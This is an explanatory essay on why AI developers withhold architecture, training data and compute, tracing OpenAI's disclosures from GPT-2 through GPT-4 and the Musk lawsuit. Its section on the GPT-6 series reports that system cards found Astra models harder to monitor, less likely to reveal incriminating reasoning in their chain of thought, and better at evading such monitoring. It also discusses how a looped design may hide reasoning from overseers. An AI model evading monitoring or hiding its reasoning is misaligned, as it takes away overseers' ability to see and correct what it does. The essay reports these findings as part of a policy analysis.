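# Withholding the architecture, training data and compute of frontier AI models: the reasons given and the case for disclosure

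## What a developer can disclose about a model, and the reasons for withholding it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are currently large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A small number of companies build them, and usually release each new model with a document, often called a "system card", that mainly covers its abilities, risks and safety tests. Around 2020, leading laboratories commonly published how they had made a model, including its design, the sources of its training text and the amount of computation used. In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 with a report that gave almost none of this information, and most leading developers now withhold much of it too.

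People disagree about whether the reasons for this secrecy are sound and how much it harms science. They also disagree about whether OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and promised to share its research, owes the public more than its competitors do. The answers depend a good deal on which fact would be disclosed and to whom.

### Architecture

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. The architecture is the model's design, which covers the type of model, the number of parameters, and how its layers are built and connected.

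OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how much a developer can disclose about a model's architecture. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced it, gives 175 billion parameters, 96 layers, a width of 12,288 (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model) and a maximum input of 2,048 tokens. The parameter count can be estimated from the layers and width, because a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, has about 12 × layers × width² parameters (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, 2020). For GPT-3 that comes to roughly 174 billion, so a developer who wants to hide a model's size must also hide its layers and width.

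A rival can roughly estimate what a model costs to run from its size, since each token of text takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. The model's exact depth and width are less useful to know. Kaplan and colleagues varied depth and width while holding the number of parameters fixed, and prediction error changed by only a few percent, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40. But their largest models had about 1.5 billion parameters, and the result covers only plain transformers. Many newer models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only part of the network. One example in *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, is Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for any one token. Knowing that a model uses such a design can matter far more to a competitor than the number of layers.

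Scientists need the architecture to compare models of different sizes or to rebuild one. Regulators mostly want a model's size to help calculate its training compute. Copyright holders have almost no use for the architecture.

### Training data

The training data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. A developer can disclose it to varying degrees by naming the kinds of source, giving their proportions, describing how it filtered them, or handing over the data itself.

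The GPT-3 paper partly discloses the model's training data. It lists five sources with their sizes and their shares of the training mix. Filtered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, made up 82 percent of the available tokens but 60 percent of the mix. Wikipedia made up less than 1 percent of the tokens but 3 percent of the mix, so the model was trained on it about 3.4 times over, and on less than half of the Common Crawl text even once. This weighting is useful to a rival because it shows which text OpenAI judged to be good. It is much less useful to an author who wants to know whether her books were included, because the paper describes Books1 and Books2, two sources with 67 billion tokens between them, only as internet-based books corpora.

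Scientists can also use the training data to check for train-test overlap, which occurs when the data contains test questions. The model may have memorised the answers, which would make its scores too high. OpenAI tried to remove such questions before it trained GPT-3, but a bug in the filter left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. OpenAI reported the bug in its paper and either left out the results it thought the bug had inflated or marked them with an asterisk. An outsider without the data could not have found the problem.

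The range of possible data sources has since grown. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a yearly scoring of what AI companies make public, has separate questions about existing public datasets, web crawling, licensed material, data from the developer's own users, work by paid human writers and labellers, and synthetic data, which other models produce. A publisher cares about crawling and licences, a chatbot user about whether her conversations went into the next model, and a regulator about both.

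### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. For an ordinary transformer, a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derived the factor of 6 by counting the operations per parameter for each token. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The count leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. The GPT-3 paper puts this part at usually less than 10 percent of the total.

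GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The paper itself gives 3.14 × 10²³ operations, because it uses the more exact count of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine that performed a million billion operations a second would need about ten years to complete them.

The same rule lets anyone who knows two of the three quantities calculate the third, so a developer who publishes a model's size and compute also reveals the amount of training text. This is one reason companies tend to withhold these figures together, even though the arguments for hiding each differ.

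A competitor can learn from a model's parameter count, training tokens and compute whether its developer used the compute well. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimated that a model with 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, should train on at least 4.3 trillion tokens to make the best use of its compute. That is about 14 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, so a laboratory with the same compute would have done better to train a smaller model on more text.

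Scientists use compute as a common scale for comparing models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), a study of skills that appear only in larger models, tabulates parameters, tokens and FLOP for models from several developers. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which covers tasks at which larger models do worse, gives compute estimates for every model it studied except GPT-4, "for which numbers are not available". Researchers can also use compute figures to estimate environmental impact. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) could calculate GPT-3's energy use because OpenAI supplied the total number of operations and measurements of its hardware.

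Regulators use compute as a rough indicator of a model's capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, which places extra duties on its provider. A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. GPT-3 would fall between the two. A provider that expects to cross the upper threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and include its estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical mechanism for verifying what developers declare, so the Commission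 largely has to trust the figure.

The rule of 6 needs care with recent models, because only the active parameters count in a mixture of experts. *UberWeb* gives Trinity Large, which trained on 17 trillion tokens, about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters by mistake would give a figure about thirty times higher and place the model above the EU's upper threshold.

The compute used for reinforcement learning has to be calculated separately. The model writes many answers to each problem, and the training program strengthens whatever led to the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8 operations per parameter for each token of those answers, 2 for writing it and 6 for learning from it, or 10 if a reference copy of the model also scores the answers. An outsider who does not know how many answers the model wrote cannot do this calculation.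 In 2023, *Inverse Scaling* could still leave out the compute used after the main training run as a small fraction of the total, but it is no longer safe to assume that the fraction is small.

Developers know their hardware, so they can use another method to calculate compute. They multiply the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. *Thomson* (2026), a report on two language models of that name, does this stage by stage. In one stage for a precursor model, 16 chips with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ran for 10,674 seconds at 30 percent of peak, which gives 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total for the larger Thomson model was about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. That total depends heavily on the share of peak speed, and using 30 percent for every stage would have made it less than half as large.

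Developers must also decide what to count as training compute. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act include the compute that a provider spends on generating synthetic training data, unless that data is public. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute spent on safety tests and other purely diagnostic work. Two figures for the same model can therefore differ without either being wrong, so readers need to know the counting method to interpret a figure.

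### Training method

The training method includes the stages of training, what each stage rewarded, and the settings the developer chose. Most language models first learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions, refuse certain requests or reason at length. The GPT-3 paper even gives details such as the batch size (3.2 million tokens for the largest model) and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters.

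The training method may be the most valuable information for a competitor, because it spares them from repeating the developer's failed experiments. Scientists can use it to trace an ability or a fault to the stage of training that produced it. Regulators can use it to see what a developer did to make a model safer, as distinct from how the model scored afterwards. The method also matters to other companies if it includes distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, because those outputs may come from a competitor's product.

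### Facts about a model and the model itself

Describing a model's architecture, training data or compute is different from releasing its weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, change it and train it further, including in ways that remove its safeguards. Someone with only a description must still gather the data, pay for the compute and train a model.

A developer can describe a model without releasing it, or do the reverse. OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020 but offered the model itself only as a paid service. Many companies now release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but say little about the training data. Releasing the weights also reveals the architecture, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers fit together, but it does not reveal the training data or compute. The European Commission explains that,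 to qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must make public the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The training data is not on that list. A fully open model also comes with its data, its training code and intermediate versions from the training run.

### Who receives the information

A developer can disclose information about a model without publishing it. It can inform a regulator, which may have a duty of secrecy. The Commission, for example, undertakes to protect trade secrets and confidential business information it obtains while supervising providers. A developer can also inform outside evaluators whose contracts limit what they may repeat. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to produce documents and can restrict who reads them. Even in the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to some third parties.

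Investors are a newer audience for developers' disclosures. In June 2026 OpenAI announced a confidential filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a first step towards selling shares to the public (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its competitor Anthropic followed in October with a 335-page public filing (KSL, *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*). Such filings deal mainly with a company's finances and the risks to its business.

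### The reasons on each side

Developers and their defenders give four main reasons for withholding. The most obvious is competition, since a company that publishes its design, data mix and methods gives its rivals the results of expensive experiments. The second is misuse, since readers might use the information to build a dangerous model or attack an existing one. Third, some developers fear that publication would help other states, or companies that take fewer precautions, catch up with them. The fourth is legal risk, since a list of sources can become evidence for authors, publishers or privacy authorities. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

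The word "security" often covers both the fear of misuse and the wish to keep a lead, but these concern different people. A criminal who reads a technical report probably lacks the computing cluster needed to use it, while a foreign laboratory may have the cluster and already know most of the report's contents.

One reason for disclosure is that scientists cannot replicate results without knowing how a model was made. Customers and researchers also want to check a developer's claims, for instance that a high test score reflects ability and not memorised answers. Disclosure helps hold developers accountable, because governments and the public can hardly judge a company's decisions without knowing what they were. Writers whose text was used in training, people whose personal data it contains and workers who labelled it also have rights at stake.

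### OpenAI's legal forms

One argument applies to OpenAI in particular, because of how it began. Its legal form has changed twice:

- December 2015: OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a nonprofit research company, with a promise to encourage its researchers to publish.
- March 2019: OpenAI (2019) created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP, under the control of the nonprofit's board. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.
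- October 2025: the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares at that point and appoints the whole board of the company; Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest.

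## GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4: how OpenAI's publications changed, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI published more about how it made GPT-3 than it had about GPT-2, and then almost nothing about how it made GPT-4. In 2019 it described GPT-2's design but withheld the trained model because it feared misuse. In 2023 it sold access to GPT-4 without describing the model's design, and its chief scientist said competition was the main reason for withholding that information.

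### GPT-2: a published design and a delayed model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gives the model's size, 1.5 billion parameters, and explains where the training text came from. Staff collected 8 million web pages, or 40 gigabytes of text, by following links posted on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from other users' votes. An accompanying paper described the architecture in enough detail that the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, could later specify most of GPT-3's design by referring to it.

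OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It released a much smaller version with 124 million parameters and code for generating text from it. (Early documents give 117 million because OpenAI had miscounted.) The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few would do so at first and that the delay would allow time for debate.

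The announcement quotes OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles. The company predicted in the charter that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing" and make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards.

OpenAI then adopted staged release, publishing smaller versions of the model before larger ones while watching for misuse. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Four universities and institutes had access to larger versions before the public did, on terms they negotiated with OpenAI.

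Opinion was divided from the start. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged the company to release the model. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the delay, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how others might misuse their releases.

### What OpenAI found during the nine months

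*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned. To look for misuse, staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence that anyone there had done so. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the participants seemed to lack the necessary skill. This method could not detect state-backed groups or sophisticated criminals, who rarely plan in public. The report adds that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

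Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, one of OpenAI's partners, showed that misuse was feasible. They trained GPT-2 further on four sets of extremist writing, each from a different ideology. The resulting models mostly kept to the ideology of their source texts and quickly picked up its vocabulary.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain studied how credible readers found GPT-2's text. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger versions. Every story continued from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements, and nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, each from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and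 rescaled the total to a range of 1 to 10.

The average credibility score was 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. Readers often explained away mistakes because the story seemed plausible, and although some suspected "fake news", none of those who commented thought a machine had written it. In an earlier test by Kreps and McCain that used hand-picked stories, readers rated those from the two largest versions about as credible as the real article.

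In its final release post, OpenAI gave the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason to publish the full model. The same figures could have been an argument against the August release, since the 774-million-parameter model OpenAI published then was almost level with the full model it was still withholding.

OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing. It was about 95 percent accurate, which the company considered too low to rely on without other evidence. OpenAI published the detector to help researchers, although people trying to evade detection could also test their text against it.

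Meanwhile, outsiders had reproduced the model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs, partly to prove that it was possible. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in November that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. Other organisations had also released larger language models since August.

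It is still unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, but the model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing. Nobody could compare the outcome with what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. Students were able to build something close to the withheld model from a published description because GPT-2 was cheap enough to train. Staged release also fails if the weights leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that its developer at first offered only as a hosted service and whose weights leaked 12 days later.

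### GPT-3: a full description and a private model

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and has never released the model's weights. The paper gave the main model's design, data sources and compute, as well as the number of layers and width of seven smaller models, which had from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The design was the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers could draw on only part of the preceding text. OpenAI trained all eight models on Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

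"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the 2020 paper on GPT-3, explained how OpenAI prepared Common Crawl, its largest source of training data. Staff reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019 to 570 gigabytes by keeping pages that resembled trusted reference collections and removing near-duplicates. A second source, WebText2, provided 22 percent of the training mix. Kaplan and colleagues had already explained that it extended GPT-2's collection of Reddit links to October 2018.

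Outsiders could not identify Books1 and Books2, two book collections that together made up 16 percent of GPT-3's training mix. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI had not released them and that both were much larger than BookCorpus, a collection of more than 11,000 books that developers had used for earlier models. Books1 and Books2 later became an issue in copyright lawsuits.

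The most valuable result for a competitor may have been the relationship between compute and performance. Earlier work had found that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute increases. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* extended the curve to 100 times more compute and found that results departed from it slightly at most. Any company that could afford the chips now had good evidence that a larger model would perform better, and a fairly complete account of how to build one.

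### GPT-4: what the report withheld and what it gave

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, is 98 pages long. In the second section, OpenAI writes that it will give "no further details" about the model's design or size, the chips and compute that went into training it, how staff put the dataset together, or how they trained the model. It cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such large models.

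The "GPT-4 Technical Report" gives a short description of the model before the words "no further details". GPT-4 was a transformer that accepted images as well as text and learned to predict the next token. Its training data included publicly available material, such as internet text, and data that OpenAI had licensed. After this main stage of training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training rewards the kinds they prefer. This second stage made little difference to exam performance, and the model did about equally well on average on multiple-choice questions with and without it.

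The report gave much more detail about test results, including a score in about the top 10 percent on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI checked whether test questions had appeared in the training data, scored each exam with and without those questions, and reported the lower score. It left out results for BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, because it found that parts of the collection had accidentally got into the training data. It also disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set for a test of school mathematics. Readers had to trust OpenAI's account of the results, the checks and the training data.

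The most informative technical part explains how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from far smaller models. Staff trained the small models by the same method and measured each one's loss, or prediction error, on OpenAI's internal computer code, which was not in the training data. They then fitted this curve:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative because more compute lowers the loss, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer used. None of the small models used more than one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

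OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems from a test called HumanEval, this time using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted a second curve:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants. The left side therefore shrinks towards zero as compute rises and the model solves more problems. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training finished. The predictions were mostly accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some abilities were harder to forecast. On one reasoning task, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

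OpenAI wrote that forecasting a model's abilities is important for safety, and hoped that registering such predictions would become a common goal in the field. But the graphs in the GPT-4 Technical Report give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the report does not state the fitted values of the constants a, b and c. Another laboratory could copy the general method, but it could not place its own models on OpenAI's curve or check the forecast.

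### The three models compared

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Layers and width | In the paper | 96 layers, width 12,288 | Withheld |
| Data sources | Web pages linked from Reddit; later, a list of the top 1,000 sources | Five sources with their shares of the mix; two book collections unidentified | "Publicly available" and licensed data |
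| Amount of data | 40 gigabytes, 8 million pages | 300 billion training tokens | Withheld |
| Total compute | No figure in the announcement | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld, apart from ratios to smaller models |
| Hardware | None in the announcement | V100 chips | Withheld |
| Training method | Objective given; training code withheld | Objective and main settings | Names of the stages only |
| Weights | Released in stages over nine months | Private | Private |

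### Sutskever's reasons

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, explained the decision to The Verge, a technology news site, the day after GPT-4's announcement. Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research* quotes him calling both reasons, competition and safety, "self evident". Sutskever said that nearly all of OpenAI had worked for a very long time to produce GPT-4, and that many companies wanted to do the same. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became capable of causing great harm.

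When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He said it made no sense to open-source AI if it was going to become extremely powerful. He had made a similar argument in a 2016 email, which became public after Elon Musk sued the company.

Vincent also asked about legal risk, since much of the text that developers collect from the web is under copyright. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology", and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could definitively state that the data contained no pirated material. Sutskever thus gave competition as the reason for withholding the data too, but his answer does not rule out a legal motive.

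Sutskever was more explicit at Stanford University. In the clip *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, April 2023), an interviewer asked whether safety or money had led OpenAI to close its models. Sutskever replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed in the competitive phase," he said, but safety would one day become the obvious reason. He gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring technicians and collecting the results. He also acknowledged the main argument for openness, that it stops power from concentrating in the few companies that build AI.

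The GPT-4 report cites competition and safety as reasons without ranking them, but Sutskever put competition first both times. His safety argument was mainly about open-sourcing models, but most of what OpenAI had just withheld was information about GPT-4, of a kind it had published about GPT-3 without releasing that model.

### The critics

The first reactions to OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 were mostly negative. Ben Schmidt, then vice president of information design at Nomic AI, objected most to the company's failure to disclose the training data. He told Vincent that people needed to know what assumptions were built into a model in order to judge where it would fail. Similarly, he said, he would not trust a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow.

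Researchers outside OpenAI can study part of this problem by prompting a model and examining its answers. OpenAI had tested GPT-2 for bias this way and found, for example, that it associated the word "criminal" with men. Such tests can reveal a bias but not where it came from, and they find only what the tester thinks to look for. OpenAI had recognised this in 2019. Solaiman and colleagues explain that it published a list of the 1,000 largest sources in GPT-2's training data, including Blogspot, GitHub and the *New York Times*, to help researchers study the model's biases. OpenAI published no such list for GPT-4, which far more people would use.

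William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to make a business decision but thought this one set a bad precedent. He said GPT-4 would go wrong and asked how outside researchers could suggest fixes without knowing how it worked. Sutskever agreed that people would learn more about models by studying them, and OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access for this purpose. Access lets researchers find faults, but to explain those faults they also need to know about the data and training.

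Other critics complained that nobody could replicate GPT-4. Few of them could have afforded to do so even with full details, but researchers can test a claim on a smaller scale. For instance, another group could use GPT-3's published settings to train the smaller models and check whether the results fell on the same curve.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons for withholding the details but shared the worry about concentrated power. In her view, companies should not make such decisions alone, and independent third parties should have a larger role in examining the risks.

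### Does publication help attackers more than defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, propose testing the safety reason by asking whether publishing research gives more help to people who want to misuse it or to people who want to prevent misuse. They thought both sides of the debate over GPT-2 had borrowed too readily from computer security, where researchers who discover a software flaw usually publish it after giving the maker time to write a fix. Gokaslan told them that this delay is often only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking much longer.

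Shevlane and Dafoe replied that software is unusually easy to repair, because a fix can remove the flaw completely and reach users automatically. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People could protect themselves by no longer trusting familiar voices, but that would be a serious loss.

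In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, an attacker benefits from a publication only if he can use the knowledge and could not have obtained it otherwise. Highly capable attackers may discover it themselves, and those with few skills or resources cannot apply it. The attackers who benefit most are in between, in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on the kind of knowledge. A new scientific idea helps experts who had nearly found it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

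The same questions apply to defenders, but it also matters whether an effective fix exists and how easily it can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow, and do not accept the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result. They tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were writing about AI research in general, and the answers to their questions differ for architecture, data and compute.

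GPT-2's history gives some support to OpenAI's position on withholding the architecture, since students built a similar model from a description of it. By 2023 this was much less of a danger, because GPT-3 already had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Sutskever said that nearly the whole company had worked on GPT-4. Well-funded companies and governments could have used GPT-4's architecture, but the spammers and fraudsters who worried OpenAI in 2019 could not.

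Knowing GPT-4's size, depth and width would not have helped defenders much either, because filters and monitoring systems work on what users type and what the model writes, however many layers it has. The safety arguments for withholding these numbers and for publishing them are therefore both weak. Both are stronger if the design contains a new idea. An idea that makes training much cheaper would help more people build a dangerous model, but defenders need to know about an idea that makes a model harder to supervise.

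Knowing that GPT-4 had learned from web pages, books and computer code would hardly help an attacker, since anyone could have guessed it. More detail carries some risk. A list of websites could show someone where to plant misleading text for the next model to learn from, and a description of what OpenAI had filtered out could help a capable developer put it back. OpenAI could have avoided most of this risk by naming its main sources without publishing its filters.

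Defenders have more to gain from knowing the data sources than the architecture, particularly when the danger is a fault in the model. Shevlane and Dafoe concentrate on deliberate misuse, but they suggest in an appendix that their framework also applies to accidents, where an important remedy is to fix the technology itself. Schmidt's point about the car and the snow is similar. OpenAI was well placed to act on what outsiders found, because it ran GPT-4 on its own servers and could change it for every user at once. On balance, these considerations favour publishing a list of the main sources. Competition is a more convincing reason for withholding the exact mix.

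**Total compute** is of little use to an attacker, who could use it to estimate the budget for a similar model but not to work out how to spend it. Well-resourced developers could also estimate the figure themselves, as outside researchers soon did.

Governments and safety researchers could have used the total compute spent on training GPT-4 to judge how many other organisations were able to build such a model, and how soon. Publishing the figure would also have given OpenAI's forecasting graphs a scale that others could use. The safety case for secrecy is weaker for total compute than for architecture or training data, although the figure has commercial value.

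OpenAI also withheld the training method, and that decision is harder to judge. The method consists largely of the insights that Shevlane and Dafoe expect to help capable groups most, and some of them may also make models safer. A developer could publish its safety methods and keep the rest private.

One safety argument applies to everything OpenAI withheld. If a race between laboratories is itself dangerous, a laboratory has a reason to tell its rivals as little as possible. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework excludes such structural risks and the wider benefits of open science, so it cannot settle this argument. In practice, the safety argument is hard to separate from the commercial one, because both are reasons to keep the same facts from the same rivals.

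### The GPT-6 series

By 2026 OpenAI's models were much closer to the ones Sutskever had warned about. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) classifies the model as the company's first to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This ability is a far stronger reason to keep weights private than any OpenAI had for GPT-2.

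The card covers safety tests at length, including results that reflect badly on the model. Its section on data and training is only three short paragraphs, which give no architecture, size, named data sources or compute, and no reason for omitting them. This matches the prediction in OpenAI's charter that the company would reduce its traditional publishing and share more safety research.

Outsiders had to learn about the architecture from the press. In September 2026 journalists reported that Astra was a "looped" transformer, which passes its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes each token. Safety researchers cared about this because they supervise models partly by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If more of the work happens inside the layers, there may be less to read. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that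 they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, fearing that other companies would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka was less alarmed. He pointed out that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, and that making a model larger would have a similar effect. He also thought the original news report might have misunderstood the method.

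OpenAI could have settled part of this dispute with a few sentences. It reports in its card that Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought, but readers cannot tell from the training section whether the design contributed. A full account of the technique might have encouraged the imitation that the experts feared. The best compromise may therefore have been to confirm the type of design and explain its effect on monitoring, without publishing enough detail for others to copy it.

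The problem continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the model's system card reports that it evaded this kind of monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests. The card also reports stronger protection against unauthorised distillation. Competitors can use distillation even if a developer publishes nothing about how it made a model.

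The GPT-6 Astra card describes the training data only as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. In July, the card for GPT-5.6 had named publicly available internet text as one source, as OpenAI had for GPT-4. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a separate document that EU law requires, discloses that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl, conversations with ChatGPT users and output from earlier GPT models. It describes the most important websites only by type, such as academic repositories and government resources, whereas OpenAI had named 1,000 sources for GPT-2.

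Neither the card's training section nor the EU summary gives the total compute, and it can't be calculated from the token count alone because OpenAI has not published Astra's size. By the rule of 6, a model trained once on 10 trillion tokens would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if it had more than about 167 billion active parameters. If reports of a looped design are correct, the rule would underestimate Astra's compute, because each token would pass through the same parameters several times.

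## Musk v. OpenAI: does a nonprofit founding create a duty to publish?

OpenAI's founders wrote in favor of openness in 2015 but never promised to publish everything. The company later reworded or deleted most of what they had written. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he had waited too long to sue, so no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its commitments or whether they included a commitment to publish.

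### What OpenAI wrote about openness, 2015 to 2020

The founders discussed limits on openness before OpenAI existed. In June 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, suggested to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". He expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied, "Agree on all". Both messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. That November, according to OpenAI's (2024) history of the dispute, Altman planned a bylaw requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

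OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation, the document that legally created it, in Delaware on 8 December 2015. A copy accompanies OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's registry of charities. In the certificate, OpenAI gave its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. It added that the technology would benefit the public and that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The certificate does not define "when applicable". Another clause irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to its stated purposes. None of the headings in the accompanying bylaws refers to the approval rule Altman had planned.

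Open-sourcing a technology normally means releasing it under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. The clause therefore fits code and model weights better than a list of data sources or a compute figure, which are only information about a technology.

Three days later OpenAI announced itself publicly. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. The commitment on patents was firmer than the one on publishing, but it didn't cover methods OpenAI kept secret, since those would not be patented.

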